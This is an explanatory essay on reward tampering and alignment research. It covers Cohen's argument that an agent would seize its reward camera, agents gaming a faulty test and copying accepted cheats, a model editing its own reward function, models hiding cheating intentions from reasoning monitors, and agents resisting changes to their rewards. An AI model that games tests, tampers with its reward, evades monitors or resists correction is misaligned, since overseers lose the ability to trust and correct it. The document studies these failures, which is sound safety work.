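Suppose a robot has time for one job and thinks its owner is equally likely to want the kitchen cleaned or the lawn mown. It could score 10 for the kitchen but only 4 for the lawn, because the grass is wet. If it asks neutrally and does what the owner wants, it expects 7. If it asks a leading question that always gets the answer "kitchen", and counts that answer as evidence, it expects 10. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) worked out when some types of agent have this motive to manipulate what they learn, and described an "indifferent" agent that doesn't. Roughly, such an agent receives compensation when its values change. Here, the robot would get six extra points if it learned that the owner wanted the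 lawn mown, so it would gain nothing by influencing the answer.

Another approach keeps the reward but changes its role. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes the reward an agent observes from the "inner" reward that reflects what people value. Tampering can make the two differ, for instance by making a sensor always report 1. The agent treats the observed reward as evidence about people's values, not as the thing to maximize. *Model-based Utility Functions* defines the agent's goal in terms of its model of the world instead of its raw input, so a photograph of a clean kitchen would not satisfy the goal if the agent knew the kitchen was dirty.

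These improve on AIXI, but somebody still has to specify what counts as evidence of what people want. Behaviour is an unreliable guide because people make mistakes, as when a chess player who wants to win blunders away a queen.

### The six assumptions of Cohen, Hutter and Osborne

In 2022 Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne set out the assumptions under which an agent that seeks reward would cause a catastrophe. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* gives their main example. A magic box displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the box, and the agent's reward is the number the camera records. All the agent's past rewards fit both the hypothesis that reward equals the number on the box and the hypothesis that it equals the number the camera records.

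Cohen went through the assumptions one by one in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview.

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it tests its hypotheses when the information is worth the cost.
3. It has no strong initial bias towards the box hypothesis.
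4. Testing is cheap.
5. The world is rich enough to offer some way of gaining lasting control over the reward.
6. An agent much more capable than people would beat them in a contest that it is possible to win.

Under the first four assumptions, the agent will hold a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. It then receives the number on the paper as its reward, which rules out the box hypothesis, so from then on it tries to control what the camera sees. The last two assumptions lead to the catastrophe, because the agent can always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and people, and people need that energy to grow food.

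The fourth assumption depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose the agent earns 0.6 per step from honest work, gives the camera hypothesis a 10% chance, and must give up at most one step's reward to test it. If the hypothesis is right, the agent can earn 1 per step afterwards. With 1,000 steps left, the test has an expected gain of about 40, far more than the 0.6 the agent could lose. With five steps left, the expected gain is only 0.16, so the test isn't worth it. Cohen therefore considers agents that plan only a short way ahead much safer.

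The third assumption fails for a chess program, because "I am rewarded for winning" is far simpler than any hypothesis about computers on Earth. It is more plausible for an agent whose work already requires it to understand cameras and computers. One interviewer suggested showing the agent the piece of paper during training and telling it that this reward doesn't count. Cohen replied that people would need some way to send that message, such as a button, and the agent could then learn that the camera's number counts unless somebody presses the button.

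For a planner that resembles AIXI, the argument's first four assumptions are convincing. The fifth is harder to judge, because it depends on how much people have connected to the agent and how closely they watch it. The argument also assumes that the agent's plans aim at reward.

### Whether trained systems seek reward

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that this last assumption is false for many systems trained by reinforcement learning. In common training methods, reward changes a system's weights so that whatever led to the reward becomes more likely. A robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin may develop a strong tendency to put rubbish in bins. If it understood that seizing control of its reward would change that tendency, it would have a reason not to seize control. Similarly, many people avoid addictive drugs even though they know the drugs would feel good.

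In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen answered that an agent faced with one new video game after another can't rely on fixed habits. It has to look for evidence of what counts as success, which the score provides. He also doubted that a system could collect far more reward than any person without trying to.

The disagreement is partly about different kinds of system. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, a post on an AI safety forum, distinguishes systems that engineers design to plan from systems that may or may not learn to plan during training. If the second kind does plan, it may also pursue a goal other than the reward. AIXI's formula explicitly maximizes reward, but nothing in a language model's design does. Turner was therefore right that reward-seeking doesn't follow from the definition of reinforcement learning. Cohen's point about new tasks applies more strongly as agents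 become more general.

A system can also fool people watching through a camera without having any theory about cameras. In 2017 OpenAI trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, using people's judgments of short video clips. The hand learned to move between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp the object, because training strengthened the movements that people rated highly.

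Language models complicate Turner's argument because they are trained on text about rewards before reinforcement learning begins. In 2025 he accepted that this made reward-seeking more likely than he had thought, though he still expected ordinary training not to produce it. In a 2024 experiment, Anthropic trained a model on tasks that rewarded increasingly serious misbehaviour, from flattering users to altering a checklist, and then gave it a chance to edit its own reward function. Nobody had trained it to do this, but it still did so in a small number of trials, fewer than 50 of about 33,000.

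### Reward hacking in groups of agents

Most of the reward hacking that developers see involves cheating on a task, not taking over the reward itself. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how such cheating spreads between AI agents, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agent sessions. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions told agents not to write code to suit particular tests, and to stop and report if the task was impossible. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer for just that input.

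The main model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's code, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Most of the difference came from one sentence, which told agents that the system would label code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record without the sentence.

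When agents could see that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% of them cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because the records came from live teams and some problems are easier to cheat on than others. Experiments with planted records are a fairer test.

| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in the record | With one |
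|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% |

Catching the cheat only partly prevented more cheating. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents saw a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance. When an AI reviewer rejected almost every cheat, 34% of the agents who then saw the rejected code still cheated. A warning from an honest teammate worked much better before the cheat was accepted. Among warned agents, 20% cheated when the cheat had no label and 82% when the record listed it as accepted.

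Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. On one of the two problems, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. On the other problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This suggests that training can prevent the behaviour, but Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and mentions another study in which an earlier Claude copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. Four-fifths of the sessions used a single model, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test.

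Nobody was training the agents during these experiments, so they had no reward signal to take control of. They seem to have treated the word "accepted" as evidence of what counted as success, much as Cohen expected capable agents to do. The record also contained working code for passing the test, which would explain why many agents copied even a cheat that had been rejected.

### Safety proposals for reward learners

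Silver and colleagues had presented an agent that collects round pebbles as a hopeful example, because such a simple reward might lead to many abilities. Vamplew and colleagues noticed its resemblance to the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips because nobody gave it any other goal. They proposed giving an agent separate rewards for its main task and for safety, law and ethics. In their research on avoiding side effects, finding safe behaviour was sometimes much harder and slower with a single reward than with several.

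However, as one reader objected, dividing a reward into channels doesn't tell the agent what people value. It also doesn't prevent tampering, since each reward still comes from a sensor or a person that the agent may be able to influence. Vamplew and colleagues still make a fair distinction between what could produce intelligence and what would be safe to build. They argue that even if a single reward were enough for general intelligence, the risks of unsafe or unethical behaviour would be unacceptable.

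"Era of Experience" discusses the worry that an agent rewarded for making paperclips could use up the Earth's resources. Silver and Sutton thought that people could correct a bad reward step by step, whenever it caused concern, long before that happened. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how the brain's rewards work, argued in April 2025 that this left the main technical problem unsolved. A capable agent that earns reward when its user seems satisfied can learn to deceive or pressure the user. If it expects people to change its reward, it also has a reason to stop them. Byrnes wants researchers to look for rewards that would lead to something like human kindness, which he thinks depends on inborn social drives.

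His objection is strongest for agents that plan far ahead and have a lot of freedom to act. Step-by-step correction works well for today's weaker systems because developers can retrain them after a failure, but it is unclear how long that will remain true.

### Predictors without goals

If prediction is enough for general intelligence, a generally intelligent system might be safer because it would have no reward to seize. In the 2022 essay "Simulators", a writer using the name Janus argued that a model like GPT-3 is a simulator, rather than an agent or a tool. It can simulate a kind doctor or a murderer, depending on the text so far, without sharing the goals of either. Safety would then depend on which characters people get the model to simulate.

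A 2025 experiment supports part of this view. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code. For instance, it said that AI should enslave people. A natural explanation is that the training made the model more likely to take on a malicious character in general.

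Simulated characters can still do real harm if somebody connects the model to a computer or a bank account. A perfect predictor could also be dangerous to consult. In 2023 Evan Hubinger and colleagues considered asking one for a safety paper from the future. If the predictor assigns a high probability to a hostile AI writing such papers by then, it will predict what that AI would write. Developers also usually train models beyond prediction. After reinforcement learning, a model no longer just continues text in a likely way, so the essay describes the leading systems of 2026 less well than it described GPT-3.

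Some of the safety benefit of training on human text may remain. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, formerly of DeepMind, told Transformer in 2026 that models trained this way pick up an approximation of human values that is "fairly close to something you can tweak" into being honest and helpful. An agent that learned entirely from its own experience would have no such starting point. The article compares this with an early OpenAI experiment in which agents in a boat-racing game drove in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race. Marblestone thinks people may have "dodged a bullet" by developing language models first.

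This is plausible, since fairly modest tuning makes most language models polite and cooperative. But human text also contains human faults. Vaid suggests that models may have learned from that text to do what a group appears to tolerate, and the agents that cheated were all first trained to predict human text.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to build AI that makes predictions but is not an agent. The Scientist AI that he and colleagues proposed in 2025 has two parts. One generates theories that could explain the data and gives each a probability, and the other uses those theories to answer questions. A language model imitates what people write, whereas Scientist AI would treat a statement as something written by a person who may be wrong or lying. People could use it to check another AI's actions and block any with more than, for example, a 1% chance of causing serious harm.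 Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to build such a system.

One difficulty is that anyone could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and then carrying out the answer. Using it as a guard is more promising, but its worst mistakes then matter more than its average accuracy. If it misses the danger in one action out of 10,000, an agent that considers a million actions could get about 100 dangerous ones past the guard. An agent searching for ways to reach a forbidden goal would tend to find them. Suwandi's result about approximate predictors points to the same problem.

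### Known methods, capability levels and computing thresholds

In 2016 Paul Christiano argued that people might build general intelligence with methods much like those they already had, without discovering anything fundamental about how minds work. He called this "prosaic" AI and said researchers should try to align it, because there would be little time to prepare if known methods turned out to be enough, and because ideas for aligning neural networks, unlike theories about ideal agents, could be tested at once. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) shows that MIRI was also considering learning systems by then. It surveys eight research areas, including how to specify a good objective and how to avoid harm when the objective isn't quite right.

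Christiano's argument doesn't require the scaling hypothesis to be true, only likely enough to prepare for. It has held up well. In 2017 he and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 human judgments of which of two clips looked better. OpenAI later used the same basic method to train GPT-3 to follow instructions, and then to make ChatGPT. Critics point out that the method also turned language models into profitable products, which sped up their development.

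If larger models gain abilities that nobody can predict from their loss, developers need to test for dangerous abilities. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied safeguards to levels of capability. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Anthropic's policy led it to introduce stricter protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make biological or chemical weapons. But companies can rewrite these policies, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It argued that stopping alone would do little good.

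Lawmakers have used the amount of computation in training as a simpler test.

| Rule | Threshold, in arithmetic operations | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ | Duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine their developers in August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶, including later tuning and reinforcement learning | Took effect in January 2026 |

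Developers know roughly how much computation they will use before they start, and very large data centres are hard to hide. But as methods improve, equally capable models can fall below a fixed threshold. If the computation needed for a given result halves every eight months, it falls tenfold in about 27 months. A model equivalent to one that needed 10²⁶ operations in January 2026 would then need only 10²⁵ by the spring of 2028, too few for California's law to cover it. A threshold also doesn't count the computation a model uses to reason after release. It works reasonably well for deciding which models to examine first, but poorly as a measure of danger.

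### Proofs of safety

Logicism lost most of its influence on how people build AI, but it survives in plans to control AI. In a 2024 paper, David Dalrymple, Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and others proposed "guaranteed safe" AI, which needs a world model that describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that the AI will meet the specification, or that the chance of violating it is below some limit. ARIA, a British research agency, set aside £59 million for a programme that Dalrymple led.

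For an AI that controls an electricity grid, the specification could be that no cable ever carries more than its rated load. Engineers have good models of grids, and a controller could propose only actions that come with a proof that they meet the specification. AI has also made proofs much easier to write since 2024, which removes one of the main practical objections.

The harder part is the world model. Suppose a proof puts the chance of disaster at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model left out something important. The overall chance of disaster could then still be as high as about 1%. For a grid, engineers can reduce that uncertainty by testing. For an AI that gives advice to millions of people, someone would need a formal model of how people react and a formal definition of harm, which is close to what McCarthy and Lenat spent decades trying to write. Provable safety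 therefore looks most useful for software, machinery and other systems with clear limits.

### Work that outlasted its principle

The safety research that kept its value usually depended on a weaker assumption than the claim that inspired it. Reward hacking is the clearest case. EURISKO, a program built on hand-written heuristics, produced a rule that took credit for other rules' discoveries, and Vaid's language models passed faulty tests. Reward hacking requires only an imperfect measure of success and a way to exploit it, and both designs had these. Learning from human judgments also remained useful when the guiding principle changed. Christiano's group first tried it on simulated robots and Atari games, and it became more important in language models.

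Other safety work could lose its value if the favoured principle changes again. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that a second model could detect much of an AI's cheating by reading its written reasoning. When they also penalized the AI for reasoning about cheating, strong training taught it to hide its intentions and it kept cheating. Even without such penalties, the method works only if people or other models can understand the reasoning. Silver and Sutton expect agents that learn from experience to find more efficient ways of thinking than human language, and reading their reasoning might then reveal little.

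The theory of reward tampering has described language models poorly, since they begin by imitating people and have no built-in aim of maximizing reward. The theory could become more useful if Silver's new company builds the agents it wants to build, which would learn without human data and plan to get reward. Those agents would be much closer to the ones that Ring and Orseau analysed.
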